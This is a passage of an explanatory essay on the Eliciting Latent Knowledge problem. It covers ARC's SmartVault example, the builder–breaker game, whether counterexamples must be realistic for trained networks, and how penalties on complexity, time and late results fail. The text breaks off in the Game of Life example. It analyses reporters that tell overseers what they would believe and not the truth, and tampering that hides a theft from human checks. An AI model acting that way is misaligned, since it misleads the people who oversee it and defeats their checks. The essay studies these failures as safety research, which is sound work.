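# Whether worst-case counterexamples to latent knowledge proposals must be realistic for trained networks

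## The problem and the game used to test proposals

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI model to report honestly information that it has but humans cannot check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on making powerful AI systems safe, named the problem in December 2021 and invited others to work on it. ARC rejects a proposed solution as soon as somebody describes one possible AI model on which it fails, even if nobody expects training ever to produce such a model. Some researchers think this is the right test for a safety method, while others doubt that we can learn much from it about the networks people actually train.

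### The SmartVault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain the problem through an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. The building is full of sensors and machinery that can stop a thief. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the machinery, so leaves that to an AI system.

The system is built around the predictor, a trained model that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries those actions out. People watch some of the forecast videos and judge whether the outcome looks good. A second model learns to predict their judgments, and a search procedure goes through many action sequences and picks one whose forecast video should look good to a human.

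Engineers train the predictor with gradient descent (often SGD, for "stochastic gradient descent"). It measures the model's error on some examples, called the loss, changes each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this a very large number of times. The engineers don't specify how the finished predictor should reason, and they may not be able to understand the internal method that gradient descent produces.

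The search selects action sequences by how good their predicted videos look, which does not guarantee that the diamond is safe. Many of the sequences are far too complicated for a person to follow, so the owner can judge them only by the video. One sequence might stop the thief while another lets the thief leave with the diamond and shows the camera a picture of it, yet both videos would look the same and get the same rating. More cameras would help for a while, and Christiano and colleagues think installing them is sensible, but they do not want to depend on them. A clever enough plan could defeat the extra cameras too, and the owner would be adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

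Yet the predictor correctly forecast that the camera would keep showing a diamond after it had stopped showing the room, and it is hard to see how it could have done so without representing the tampering somewhere in its internal state. In this sense the predictor "knows" that the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues offer no formal definition of knowledge. They keep to cases that nobody would dispute, where the question is concrete and the right answer is clear-cut. Humans may still be unable to settle such a question by looking. In the discussion below *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's post announcing the work, Cotra wrote that the thief may use technology beyond human comprehension, so long as people can understand the outcome, which is that the diamond is no longer in the room.

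### Two ways to answer a question

If the owner could ask the predictor whether the diamond is still there and get an honest answer, the search could discard every plan that ends in tampering. So ARC adds a second component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. Training has to produce a good reporter, and describing what a good reporter would do requires some description of how the predictor makes its predictions.

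ARC's working assumption is that the predictor and the human who judges the videos each reason with a Bayes net, and that the two nets have different nodes. A Bayes net is a diagram of a probability model. Each node stands for a variable, such as whether a thief is in the room or the voltage on a wire, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. Once the values of some nodes are known, the net determines the probabilities of the others, and working these out is called inference.

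To compare the two candidate reporters, let *b* be the video so far, *a* the actions and *v* the video that follows. The predictor infers a probability distribution P(*z*, *v* | *b*, *a*) from *b* and *a*, where *z* stands for all the hidden nodes in its net. If it predicts a diamond on screen because a thief will have hacked the camera, the hack has to appear somewhere in *z*. The human sees *b*, *a* and *v*, and infers a distribution Q(*h* | *b*, *a*, *v*) over the nodes *h* of the human net, such as "where the diamond is".

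ARC wants the reporter to be a direct translator, which converts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. It applies a function to the predictor's hidden nodes, *h* = *f*(*z*), and answers from the result. Suppose the human net has a node for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault" and "in a robber's pack", while the predictor's net has a node for every point in space, recording what is there. The translator searches those points for the diamond and checks which of the human's descriptions covers its location. Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no general recipe for *f* and no proof that one always exists. They work with examples where the right *f* is clear.

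ARC worries about a reporter called the human simulator, which says what a human would believe after seeing the same observations. It takes *b*, *a* and *v* from the predictor, ignores everything else in *z*, and computes Q(*h* | *b*, *a*, *v*) itself. The two reporters answer the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" as follows.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
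|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| The thief hacks the camera, then takes the diamond | The diamond | No | Yes |

These names are still in use. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a paper on training language models under checks of varying quality, introduces the problem with the same two names.

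### Why training cannot tell them apart

The reporter is trained on questions that people have answered. People can answer reliably only when they can see what happened, so the training data leaves out cases where the camera has been hacked. In the remaining cases, the translator and the simulator give the same answers and have exactly the same loss, so a perfect training score is no evidence about which one training produced.

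Labelling errors make the problem worse. If people sometimes mislabel a scene because the video misled them, the human simulator copies the mistake and the direct translator does not, so the simulator gets the better score. Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling errors aside, because they see several promising ways to reduce or tolerate them and because the two reporters would still tie even with flawless labels.

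Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have since proved versions of both points. Their proofs use causal influence diagrams, which resemble Bayes nets but have extra nodes for an agent's decisions and the score it receives. They use the term "evaluation simulator" because the evaluator need not be a person. Their theorems concern agents that choose optimally. One theorem shows that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that stays optimal however conditions shift is the evaluation simulator. Another shows that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, any training method that does not favor any of the agents that do equally well in training *may* produce the simulator.

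The paper illustrates this with a model that learns to say whether pieces of computer code are correct. An engineer labels the training examples, all of them correctly. The model could have learned to predict whether code is correct, or to predict what the engineer would say. These predictions differ only for code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

The theorem shows that good feedback does not rule out the bad outcome. It does not give the probability that gradient descent would lead to that outcome, and it applies only to methods that do not favor one top scorer over another. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so the proof does not cover difficulties that arise when their concepts differ.

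### One round of the game

ARC tests proposals in a game between a builder, who proposes a training strategy, and a breaker, who describes a case in which it fails. The simplest strategy, which Christiano and colleagues use as their baseline, is to train the reporter on easy questions and hope that it will answer hard ones honestly too.

1. The builder sets out the strategy. A weak AI operates the vault, so that people can tell everything that is going on from the video and the actions. It sometimes tampers with the camera, but so clumsily that they always notice. People answer questions about these scenes, and gradient descent fits the reporter to their answers.
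2. The breaker gives a test case, which is a description of how the predictor and the human happen to reason. Here both do inference in Bayes nets, and the nets differ.
3. The builder says which reporter the strategy should produce in that test case. Here it is the direct translator.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the same training could produce, which here is the human simulator. The test case and the bad reporter together make up a counterexample.
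5. The builder may object that the story is implausible. This can mean asking the breaker for more detail and finding a contradiction in it, or arguing that training would find the good reporter after all.

The hope behind the baseline is reasonable, because the predictor already has to understand the scene in order to forecast it, and translating that understanding into words may well be the most natural way to answer a question. But at the last step the builder needs an argument that training will find this translator rather than the human simulator, and the two reporters have the same loss. Christiano and colleagues say only that it is not obvious which one gradient descent would find. The breaker wins by showing that the human simulator is possible, without having to say how likely it is, and the builder then has to propose something else.

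If the builder had won, the breaker would have looked for another counterexample. The game can end with a strategy that nobody manages to break, which would then be ready for experiments. It can also end with a test case that defeats every strategy anyone can think of, which makes it doubtful whether ELK is possible at all.

### Better data, and then penalties

After losing with the baseline, the builder can try to improve the data by having a person operate the vault, try to fool the onlookers, and then label the scene. The operator knows what the trick was, so a reporter that simulates an onlooker will get some answers wrong. The breaker replies with a better simulator, which does the best inference it can in the human net. It accounts for the tricks that human operators come up with, but still misses an attack that exploits physics no human knows.

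AI assistants could perhaps teach people the physics, but the breaker can object that this would take too much computation. ARC wants a competitive solution, meaning one that takes little more computation than training the same model without the safety measure. Gradient descent might acquire knowledge with far less computation than any process that also explains it to people. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could explain why a given protein folds as it does. The second could easily take much more computation to train.

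The builder's next proposal is more speculative. Instead of teaching people step by step, the builder would search directly for the changes to the human net that let people make the best predictions, and have people adopt those changes. The breaker then supposes that the best net has no node for "diamond" or "robber". This is an ontology mismatch, a difference between the concepts the predictor uses and the concepts humans use. A person with such a net could predict the video very well and still not know how to tell whether the diamond is in the room.

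Since better data does not seem to be enough, the builder turns to a regularizer, a penalty added to training so that it prefers some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Training now looks for the reporter *r* with the lowest L(*r*) + R(*r*), where L is the loss and R is the penalty, instead of the lowest L(*r*) alone. The human simulator and the direct translator have the same L, so training favors the one with the lower R. The obvious choice is to penalize complexity. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how a human reasons, while the direct translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to ours, and one might expect the dictionary to be shorter.

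Outsiders played this game in early 2022, when the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a contest for ELK proposals and received 197. A proposal could win between $5,000 and $20,000 if ARC thought it dealt with every counterexample listed by then, and 32 proposals won. Winning did not mean that a proposal solved ELK, since ARC could still answer it with a new counterexample that made a further pessimistic assumption about the predictor. *ELK prize results* groups the main families of entries by the counterexamples to them.

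### The dispute

Christiano and colleagues agree that no trained network reasons by inference in one tidy Bayes net. They expect any real predictor to be messy, with rough heuristics in some places, different models for different situations, and perhaps methods that nobody has thought of. They still reject the baseline. They write that "our training strategy is not allowed to fail" if the predictor happens to use a Bayes net, because such a predictor is neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible.

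This strict standard rejects a proposal if it fails for even one predictor that is logically consistent and physically possible. A realistic standard would instead reject a proposal only if it fails for a predictor that gradient descent would plausibly produce. The baseline fails the strict standard. Whether it also fails the realistic one depends on which reporter gradient descent would find when the predictor is an ordinary trained network, and the Bayes-net counterexample does not show which one it would find.

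## What a counterexample is allowed to assume

Christiano and colleagues require a training strategy to work if training produces the Bayes-net predictor, "regardless of how likely that is". They want a strategy that gets an AI to report what it knows "no matter how SGD shapes its mind internally". The builder therefore cannot defend a proposal by arguing that the predictor on which it fails is a one-in-a-billion case.

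ARC accepts only a particular kind of failure as a counterexample. Read literally, the strict standard would make the breaker's job trivial, because the breaker could describe a predictor that has never learned what a diamond is. Such a predictor is logically and physically possible, and a reporter attached to it would get questions about diamonds wrong, but ARC doesn't count this as a counterexample. A counterexample also makes assumptions about the people who answer the training questions, the bad reporter, and how much computation everybody can use, and ARC wants more realism from some of these assumptions than from others.

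### Which wrong answers count

The breaker has to show that the model gave a bad answer although it knew better. Christiano and colleagues split this into three conditions:

- The model understands the question. It is enough if the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean.
- The answer is unambiguously wrong. The question concerns something concrete that people can easily understand, and the situation is a central example of it and not a borderline one.
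- The model knows that the answer is wrong. The clearest sign is that it correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while denying that the event happened.

The third condition is the hardest to apply without a definition of knowledge. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues list some signs of knowledge, several of which concern how the predictor gets its low loss. In the case of a thief hacking the camera, some feature of the predictor's computation should reliably correlate with hacking and help explain why the predictor forecasts well. If the thief has taken the diamond, a working camera would show an empty pedestal, so a forecast of a diamond would have a much higher loss without the hack. If the reporter answers that nobody touched the camera, its answer contradicts a fact on which the forecast depended.

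A builder may still argue that a predictor that shows all of these signs did not really know the answer, and ARC leaves that decision to human judgment.

The second condition rules out many cases a breaker might want to use. Suppose an AI understands that viruses cause flu, while its overseers believe in miasma, or bad air. The AI might say almost anything about miasma, and Christiano and colleagues would not accept the case as a compelling counterexample, because the overseers' idea of miasma is too vague to make any answer clearly wrong. They treat explanations similarly. If Bob picks the number 7 at random, and tiny machines in his brain nudged him towards it, the reporter may attribute his choice to chance. But if a machine has replaced the part of Bob's brain that recalls facts, and it makes him say "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, a reporter that says he answered correctly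 because he learned it at school is unambiguously wrong.

The model must also be capable. In *My research methodology* (2021), an earlier post about how he looks for alignment methods, Christiano rejects failure stories that require the model to be too weak. He sees no need to solve alignment for models that cannot speak a natural language or roughly understand what people want. The breaker may therefore assume that the predictor reasons very simply, but must also assume that this reasoning works extremely well.

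### The predictor

Within these limits, the breaker may choose any possible predictor. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) likes Bayes nets because it is easy to say what an honest reporter would do with one. Christiano wrote in the discussion below ARC's announcement of ELK that he did not think a Bayes net predictor was a particularly realistic possibility. ARC also tries other simple cases, such as a predictor that makes logical deductions from premises supplied by a neural network.

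The builder can object to the described network only by finding a contradiction, either within the description or between the description and what we know about the physical world, so it isn't enough to argue that gradient descent would never produce such a network.

The breaker has to describe a specific failure. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, pointed out in a comment on Christiano's post that one story seems to work against every algorithm. In that story, the designers overlooked some circumstance, the model learned a habit that fails in that circumstance, and then the circumstance arose. Christiano replied that he starts with this story, then asks how the model is thinking and why that makes it do harm. He drops the story if the details contradict each other. He can't fill in every detail of a network with billions of parameters, so at some point he has to judge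 that the rest could be filled in.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) further narrowed the range of counterexamples for its contest in early 2022. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, it advised entrants not to worry about predictors that had learned something more complicated than inference, such as running their own search for ways to reach a goal. Entrants did have to worry if their own training scheme might encourage a model to start such a search. A proposal that passed would therefore still have to handle other predictors to meet the full strict standard.

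### The human

Assuming that the human also uses a Bayes net is stranger than assuming that the network does. Nobody knows how a future network will reason, so it could conceivably use one. But people already exist, and Xu, who co-wrote ARC's report, readily agreed in the discussion that real humans probably don't model the world this way.

A reader called the assumption that humans reason with a Bayes net a crucial premise and asked ARC to justify it. Cotra answered that she thinks of it as an extension of the worst-case assumption. The beings whose values we want to preserve could have reasoned with a Bayes net. She considers such a world logically consistent and physically possible, and would not want alignment to fail there. So the builder "can't invoke unrealism to dismiss the counterexample", even when the unrealistic part is the human.

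The reader then raised a good objection. A worst-case solution works in every case, but a strategy that works when people use Bayes nets could still fail when they don't, which seems to show that Bayes nets are not the worst case. The reader had assumed that Bayes nets were part of the rules of the game. Cotra replied that the builder may concentrate on them only because the breaker happened to choose them. If a strategy handles them, the breaker can respond with a human who thinks differently.

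Christiano added that the builder can exploit the difference between real people and a Bayes net too, by proposing an algorithm that relies on something people can do and a Bayes net leaves out. But the builder can't dismiss the counterexample just because real people are different.

Cotra's answer makes the standard very strict, since it requires a strategy to work for beings who don't exist. That answer matters much less if the same counterexample can be built around a more realistic human. Xu wrote that ARC knew of no concrete model of human reasoning to which its arguments would not apply. This is somewhat reassuring, but ARC had tried only a handful of simple models, and the reader remained a little wary.

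### The bad reporter

ARC's contest rules let the builder argue that a bad reporter is unrealistic for the model to learn, for example because a regularizer would penalize it. In the discussion of *My research methodology*, Christiano describes testing his own failure stories similarly. He tries to show that some other model would do better in training or be easier for training to find.

The builder may object that gradient descent would never produce the reporter in a counterexample, but may not make the same objection about the predictor, even though gradient descent produces both. I think the best explanation is that the builder designs the reporter's training but has to accept the predictor more or less as given.

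ARC's formal statement of the problem starts from an architecture, a loss function and an optimization algorithm that somebody already wants to use. The builder may modify them, but the new model has to do the original job about as well and take about as long to run. When a reader of the announcement raised the idea of training more interpretable networks, ARC replied that it was open to changing how the predictor is trained, but that the builder would need to show that performance did not suffer. Networks whose neurons each respond to several unrelated concepts may perform better, in which case ELK has to cope with them.

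The bad reporter is also limited, since it has to do well in training and be something a computer could run. The breaker first proposed a reporter that predicts human operators' answers by doing *perfect* inference in the human's Bayes net. No reporter could do this, because a net that covers the real world includes problems that would take too much computation to solve, such as recovering a message from its encrypted form. So the breaker settled for the best inference the reporter can do.

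A very general way to invent a bad reporter is to assume that "you get what you train for". If the builder proposes to train with a loss function L, the breaker imagines a model that chooses its answers to minimize L. In the baseline strategy, this model is the human simulator. If the builder adds a check that answers to different questions are consistent, the breaker imagines a model that gives whatever answers will look consistent to the people checking.

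The Alignment Research Center allows the builder to reply either by showing that training would not produce a model like this, or by showing that the approach works even when the model is deliberately strategizing about how to lower its loss. The second reply places a demanding requirement on the loss function, since honest answers would have to be the best way for such a model to get a low loss.

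### The computing budget

The human's Bayes net represents everything people understand after AI assistants have helped them, but a competitive solution leaves only limited computation for training those assistants. The breaker also assumes that the predictor knows things people could not learn within that limit.

ARC expects that people could eventually understand these things with enough time or help, so the counterexample depends heavily on the limit. It also depends on the guess that a model acquires this knowledge through gradient descent more easily than people acquire it through science. The reverse might be true for some kinds of knowledge, and Christiano and colleagues don't estimate how often. The breaker may assume the unfavorable answer until the builder gives a reason to reject it.

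The compute budget is larger than it sounds. Training a reporter probably takes far less data than training a predictor, so the builder can use much more compute on each example. In a reply to readers of the report, ARC mentions assistants with 10 to 100 times as much computation time as the predictor.

The breaker must also respect the limit on the reporter's computation. If people answer questions with help from assistants who are each as clever as the predictor, simulating the whole team would take more computation than the reporter has. The breaker must again fall back on a reporter that makes its best guess from what the team could understand. The builder might then win by finding training questions on which such guesses are reliably worse than translating what the predictor has already worked out.

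### The nine features

By the time of the contest, ARC had collected enough counterexamples to write down what they had in common. The rules list nine features of a situation in which ELK seems especially hard. In plain words:

1. The predictor's concepts can be so different from the human's that any direct translator between them is very complex to specify.
2. The human's Bayes net is simpler than the predictor's, by as wide a margin as the breaker likes.
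3. The predictor's net can be as large as the breaker likes, and a single human concept can depend on a fixed share of the whole net. Translating then takes as much computation as the breaker likes.
4. The human simulator has an easy job. It can do inference in the human's net cheaply, and well enough to match the direct translator on any question that a human interrogator thinks of.
5. A model that is working out an answer can sometimes tell what people will believe before it can tell what is true.
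6. Although the predictor's net is huge, it has a short description, shorter than that of the human's net. A few physical laws can generate an enormous simulation in this way.
7. Some plans involve tampering that the predictor foresees and that looks perfectly normal to people.
8. After the tampering, it may be that nothing anybody does will reveal it. The camera and the controls might now be connected to a convincing simulation instead of the vault.
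9. Some undetectable tampering has nothing in common with detectable tampering that a person could recognize. In particular, nobody can start on the undetectable plan and then turn it into a detectable one.

ARC added most of these nine assumptions to defeat particular proposals, such as penalties on complexity or computation time. A new proposal has to work when all nine hold at once, unless one can argue that some of them are impossible or that they cannot all be true together.

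The second and sixth features are compatible, even though the human's net is simpler than the predictor's under one and the predictor's net has the simpler description under the other, because a net can have vastly more nodes than the human's and still take fewer words to specify. Similarly, the rules of a board game fit on a page, while a diagram with a node for every square at every moment of a long game would fill a book.

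The third feature is more vulnerable. Christiano and colleagues illustrate it with a predictor that thinks in terms of low-level physics, and they concede that the example "could not be scaled indefinitely since the physical world only has finite complexity". So if the predictor has to be physically possible, "as large as the breaker likes" cannot be quite literal for this example. They think other mismatches between concepts could also make translation difficult. A builder who wanted to use the limit would have to show that it is reached early enough to matter, and that the proposed training still finds the translator when the predictor is that large.

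Readers also tested the eighth feature in an exchange below the Alignment Research Center's announcement. Christiano imagined a box that feeds the camera what people would expect to see if all were well. Another commenter objected that once the box is in place, the predictor expects the same future observations as it would if the diamond were safe. Its model of the world then behaves like that of a predictor that believes the diamond is there, so there may be no hidden knowledge left to elicit. If this is right, the eighth feature conflicts with the requirement that the model know better.

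Christiano answered that the model knows about the tampering because it had to reason about how the tampering would work to predict its result. The counterexample therefore works as long as the reporter can look at the whole sequence of events. It is less clear what the model knows if it sees only the end. Christiano also conceded that tampering that never leaves a sign seems pretty unrealistic, and that more realistic kinds should be much easier to catch. He wrote that one extreme case in the same exchange was exactly the kind he would give "because it is so clean". He believed there were more realistic counterexamples, but a clean one let him analyze a proposal without first settling how real networks behave.

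### Throwing a counterexample out

Christiano once rejected one of his own failure stories because it was impossible. He describes the story in *My research methodology* as a problem for imitative generalization, the proposal to search for changes to the human's Bayes net that let people make the best predictions.

In the story, an AI learns to model the world entirely in terms of things like atoms. It predicts what people will do by simulating the atoms they are made of. The training data is stored on a computer, which is also made of atoms, so the AI learns to read the data directly off the simulated computer. It can do this without learning how atoms relate to diamonds, people or anything else we care about.

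Suppose the builder now searches for a model that people can use to predict the same data. The search scores each candidate on how well it predicts and on how plausible it was to begin with, and every extra claim makes a candidate less plausible. The search keeps the facts about atoms because the predictions need them. It leaves out facts such as "this arrangement of atoms is a diamond", which add claims without improving the predictions, since the AI's method for reading off the data already works without them. People can then forecast the video very well but cannot tell whether somebody has hacked the camera.

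Christiano found that this could not happen. The computer running the simulation is part of the world that the AI has to predict. A detailed simulation of that world would have to include every atom of the computer, and the computer cannot simulate itself in that much detail. The story was inconsistent, so it did not count against the proposal.

The AI must reason about some parts of the world in a rough, high-level way, but its model could still be lower-level than anything people are used to. Christiano thought that, more realistically, the model might just be alien and simpler than ours. In either case, nothing in the search favors including the facts that connect the AI's concepts to human ones, so the original problem returns. Christiano concluded that something like the repaired story could probably happen, and went back to improving or replacing imitative generalization.

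The objection had removed an impossible detail, but the failure did not depend on it. To rule out the counterexample, the builder would have needed to find a contradiction in every version of the story that still ends with people unable to check the camera. Christiano allows one other response when every algorithm he can think of looks doomed. He may add an assumption about the world that would make alignment possible and discard the stories that violate it. He wants anyone who does this to state the assumption openly and explain why it is acceptable to fail in an unrealistic story.

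## How extreme assumptions defeat each penalty on dishonest reporters

Every penalty in ARC's report works for some predictors and fails for others. Christiano and colleagues say that none of their penalties ultimately succeeds, but that the penalties make dishonest reporting harder and narrow the situations in which training produces a dishonest reporter. If they had a powerful AI and very little time to prepare, they would train many reporters with different combinations of penalties and treat a plan as dangerous if any reporter mentioned tampering.

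Narrowing the set of failures counts in a proposal's favor under the realistic standard but not under the strict one. Under the realistic standard, it therefore matters how extreme a predictor has to be before each penalty fails.

A penalty only has to break the tie between the human simulator and the direct translator, so even a small difference is enough.

### Penalizing complexity

The builder hopes a complexity penalty will favor honest reporters, because translating the network's knowledge into human concepts should take less space than modeling all of human reasoning. The builder can increase the difference by training a separate reporter for one kind of question, such as which places contain diamonds. A translator then has to define only a few concepts, while a human simulator still needs the whole human model, because what people conclude about the diamond depends on what they believe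 about cameras and thieves.

The breaker responds by making the predictor's net bigger. The human simulator's complexity stays the same, because it depends only on the human's net. But the translator may have to define each human concept in terms of more and more of the predictor's nodes, and Christiano and colleagues see no obvious limit to how complicated those definitions could get. Eventually the definitions are longer than the model of the human, even for one narrow kind of question.

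To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the human simulator has a complexity of 10⁹ units whatever the predictor is like. The direct translator has a complexity of 10⁷ × *k* units, where *k* is a mismatch factor that grows as the predictor's concepts get further from ours.

| Mismatch factor *k* | Direct translator | Human simulator | Training prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁷ | 10⁹ | The translator |
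| 10 | 10⁸ | 10⁹ | The translator |
| 100 | 10⁹ | 10⁹ | Neither |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰ | 10⁹ | The simulator |

The penalty favors honesty when *k* is below 100 and dishonesty when *k* is above 100. Under the strict standard, the breaker may choose *k* = 1,000, and the proposal fails. Under the realistic standard, someone has to find out whether *k* is above 100 in trained networks, and the counterexample includes no estimate of its value.

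Limiting *k* doesn't necessarily make the penalty work. In this example, the penalty would always work if *k* could never exceed 50, but a limit of a trillion would be too high to help.

The crossover point can also move. If translating for one narrow question takes only 10⁵ × *k*, the translator takes less than the human simulator until *k* reaches 10,000. If instead simulating a human takes less, the translator loses its advantage sooner. This could happen in a fairly ordinary way, since a predictor that forecasts what people do already contains a model of how they think, and the reporter might reuse it. If reusing that model brings the human simulator down to 10⁶, the simulator beats the translator even at *k* = 1.

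Christiano and colleagues think that borrowing is almost inevitable if the predictor and the reporter train together. They leave it out of their main counterexamples because a builder might find a way to prevent it, and a reporter that models people on its own could still be simpler than an honest one. That makes sense if the goal is a method that always works, but if counterexamples must be realistic, borrowing may matter more because it doesn't require an enormous predictor.

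Their clearest example of a growing mismatch (a growing *k*) is a predictor that thinks in terms of low-level physics. Its reporter has to say how many people are in a room, and the breaker can keep adding layers between the two descriptions of the world: rigid bodies, then molecules, then atoms, then fields. They concede that the example "isn't particularly realistic" and that the mismatch can't grow forever. In a footnote, they add that if a deep mismatch in physics did occur, a suitable penalty would probably pick out the translation relatively easily.

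They worry much more about messy mismatches, in which a network thinks in ways that have no short explanation in human terms. They find it plausible that translation is already quite complex for existing networks. That would make *k* large in practice, even if *k* has a limit.

### Footnote 14

Christiano and colleagues do not expect the messiness of real networks to make honest reporters easier to train, but they acknowledge in footnote 14 that it may affect when a method fails.

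"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives a self-described caricature of a method that works as long as the predictor's Bayes net has fewer than 10⁹ parameters. With a realistic, messy AI, the method might keep working up to 10¹² parameters, because most of those parameters don't belong to a single large model in which the AI does inference.

These illustrative numbers show how a counterexample that is correct for a tidy predictor can be off by a factor of a thousand for a real one. The method still fails if networks keep growing, but it might be very useful before then, and the strict standard leaves this out.

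The footnote doesn't show that real networks are safe up to some larger size. Messiness could also cause problems. If a network uses different methods in different situations, an honest reporter may need a separate dictionary for each.

### Penalizing computation time

The human simulator has to do inference in the human's net to answer even one question, whereas the translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. The builder might therefore penalize reporters for the time they take.

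Looking things up also takes time. Christiano and colleagues point out that if the predictor has 10¹³ nodes, answering almost any question may mean looking at a large number of them, which can take a long time in total even if each step is quick. If the simulator always took the same amount of time, the calculation with *k* would apply here too.

But the simulator may need more time as the questions get harder. Suppose people could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The vault's operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and uses number 9 to hack the camera. An onlooker thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates the onlooker gets this question wrong.

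To do as well as the translator, the simulator has to check all hundred weaknesses. The translator can reuse the predictor's work, since the predictor had to identify the right weakness to forecast the video. The work this saves may grow as the predictor gets more powerful, so the breaker can't be sure of winning just by making the predictor bigger.

The breaker therefore also assumes that the inference problems in the training data are not too hard. A hundred checks may take little computation compared with searching an enormous net. The operator could set a much harder puzzle, such as decrypting a message, but the predictor probably couldn't solve it either, so the translator would have nothing to look up. The builder needs puzzles that the predictor solves anyway and that would take the simulator a long time to solve again.

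Christiano and colleagues say that this counterexample "offers much more hope" than the earlier ones. They cannot rule out a clever dataset that gives the translator a large enough advantage. The Alignment Research Center's contest rules allow for the same possibility, since the algorithm's designer might find a trick for generating hard enough questions.

If the predictor's size is limited, the counterexample works only if solving the training puzzles takes less time than searching the largest predictor in use. When the predictor is small, the translator is still faster, even if the puzzles are easy.

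### Penalizing the use of late results

The predictor works out what will happen in the vault before it produces the video. A reporter that waits for the finished video before answering a question about the diamond is therefore suspicious, because it could have looked at the predictor's earlier results about the diamond itself.

The builder can penalize the reporter for all the computation needed to produce whatever it reads from the predictor. The penalty must also cover the reporter's own computation, because otherwise the reporter could read only the earliest inputs and redo the predictor's work without penalty.

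Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and leaves with the diamond, and the screen rips much later. The translator can say that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has worked out that the theft will happen. The human simulator has to wait, because people will believe the diamond is safe unless they see the rip.

The breaker proposes a reporter that reads the predictor's results in order and stops as early as possible. It says "the diamond is safe" if it finds either that the diamond will stay in the room or that people will *believe* it will. A more careful thief might first rig the camera to show the diamond whatever happens, then steal it only if nobody can tell. Once the thief has rigged the camera, the predictor may not yet have computed whether the theft will happen, but its results already show that people will see a diamond, so the reporter stops there and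 says the diamond is safe.

This shortcut does not lower the reporter's accuracy in training, because what people believed about the training questions was true. Training favors the shortcut if it saves time on even some of those questions.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a search for a shortcut succeeds once in a hundred attempts and saves 10⁹ steps when it does. The average saving is 10⁷ steps per attempt, so searching is worthwhile if it takes fewer steps than that. Christiano and colleagues use a very large predictor to make even long searches worthwhile. A smaller predictor would be enough if the shortcut were easy to find.

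The essential assumption is that a reporter can sometimes predict what people will believe before it can determine the truth. This is much less extreme than assuming an arbitrarily large network. For example, a person who sees someone install a convincing fake can often guess what visitors will think without knowing what will happen to the original.

The same counterexample defeats several similar proposals. In *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center describes contest entries that penalize a reporter for reading too many of the predictor's internal values. It replies that determining what people will believe may require fewer values than determining what is true. The builder could instead decide in advance which values the reporter may read. But the predictor might keep a list of claims about the world in its own language, and a particular fact could appear anywhere in the list,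 so the chosen values might not include it.

The bad reporter in this counterexample still uses direct translation when it can't find a shortcut. Christiano and colleagues think better penalties could plausibly make a typical bad reporter rely on direct translation in this way, though they put the chance below 50 percent. The remaining problem would be to remove the shortcuts while keeping the direct translation.

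### Penalizing reporters that work with many predictors

A translator depends on the details of its predictor. To tell whether a diamond is in the room, it might check whether the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes are equal. If somebody rearranges the network, this check gives meaningless answers. The human simulator needs only the video and can work with any predictor that represents the video in the same way.

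The builder can therefore add to the complexity penalty a second penalty, equal to the logarithm of the number of predictors the reporter works well with. A reporter works well with a predictor, roughly, if its answers look plausible to people.

A commenter on the Alignment Research Center's contest rules explained why a logarithm makes sense. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe the predictor, and the reporter gives consistent answers with only eight possible predictors. Given the reporter, we need only 3 bits to specify which of the eight we mean, because 2³ = 8, so we save 997 bits. Adding this logarithm to the reporter's complexity therefore gives the length of a description of both models.

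The breaker replies with a reporter that has memorized the predictor. Before each answer, the reporter quickly spot-checks the predictor it has been given. If this is the one it memorized, it simulates a human, and otherwise it answers nonsensically. This reporter works with exactly one predictor, so the new penalty is log 1 = 0.

Memorizing the predictor makes the reporter more complex. Let *H* be the complexity of the human simulator, *P* the length of the predictor's description and *T* the complexity of the direct translator, all in bits. The bad reporter's penalty is about *H* + *P*. The translator's penalty is at least *T*, since the logarithm can't be negative. If *T* is greater than *H* + *P*, the translator must receive the larger penalty.

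If *P* is 1,000 and we invent a value of 5,000 for *H*, the translator loses whenever it needs more than 6,000 bits. If *P* is 1,000,000, the translator could win with up to 1,005,000 bits, if it works with few enough other predictors. So the breaker needs a predictor that takes few bits to describe but many bits to translate.

Christiano and colleagues think this penalty has significant promise when the reporter is much less complex than the predictor, a case they call "apparently typical". Their counterexample therefore depends on a predictor that is probably unusual by their own account.

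### The Game of Life

Christiano and colleagues construct an example of such a predictor with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbors, a dead cell becomes alive if it has exactly three, and every other cell dies or stays dead. The rules take a few lines to write down, but they work on a grid of any size, for any number of steps.

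In the example, the grid is the whole world. The predictor considers histories of the grid that follow the rules, discards those that don't fit the observations so far, and uses the rest to forecast what comes next.

People in this world can see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000 cells. They explain changes in these numbers in terms of objects. One kind of object has size 5 and moves diagonally. Another has size 13 and moves along the rows or columns. When two objects collide, they become a confusing "active" region, which may later settle down or send out new objects.

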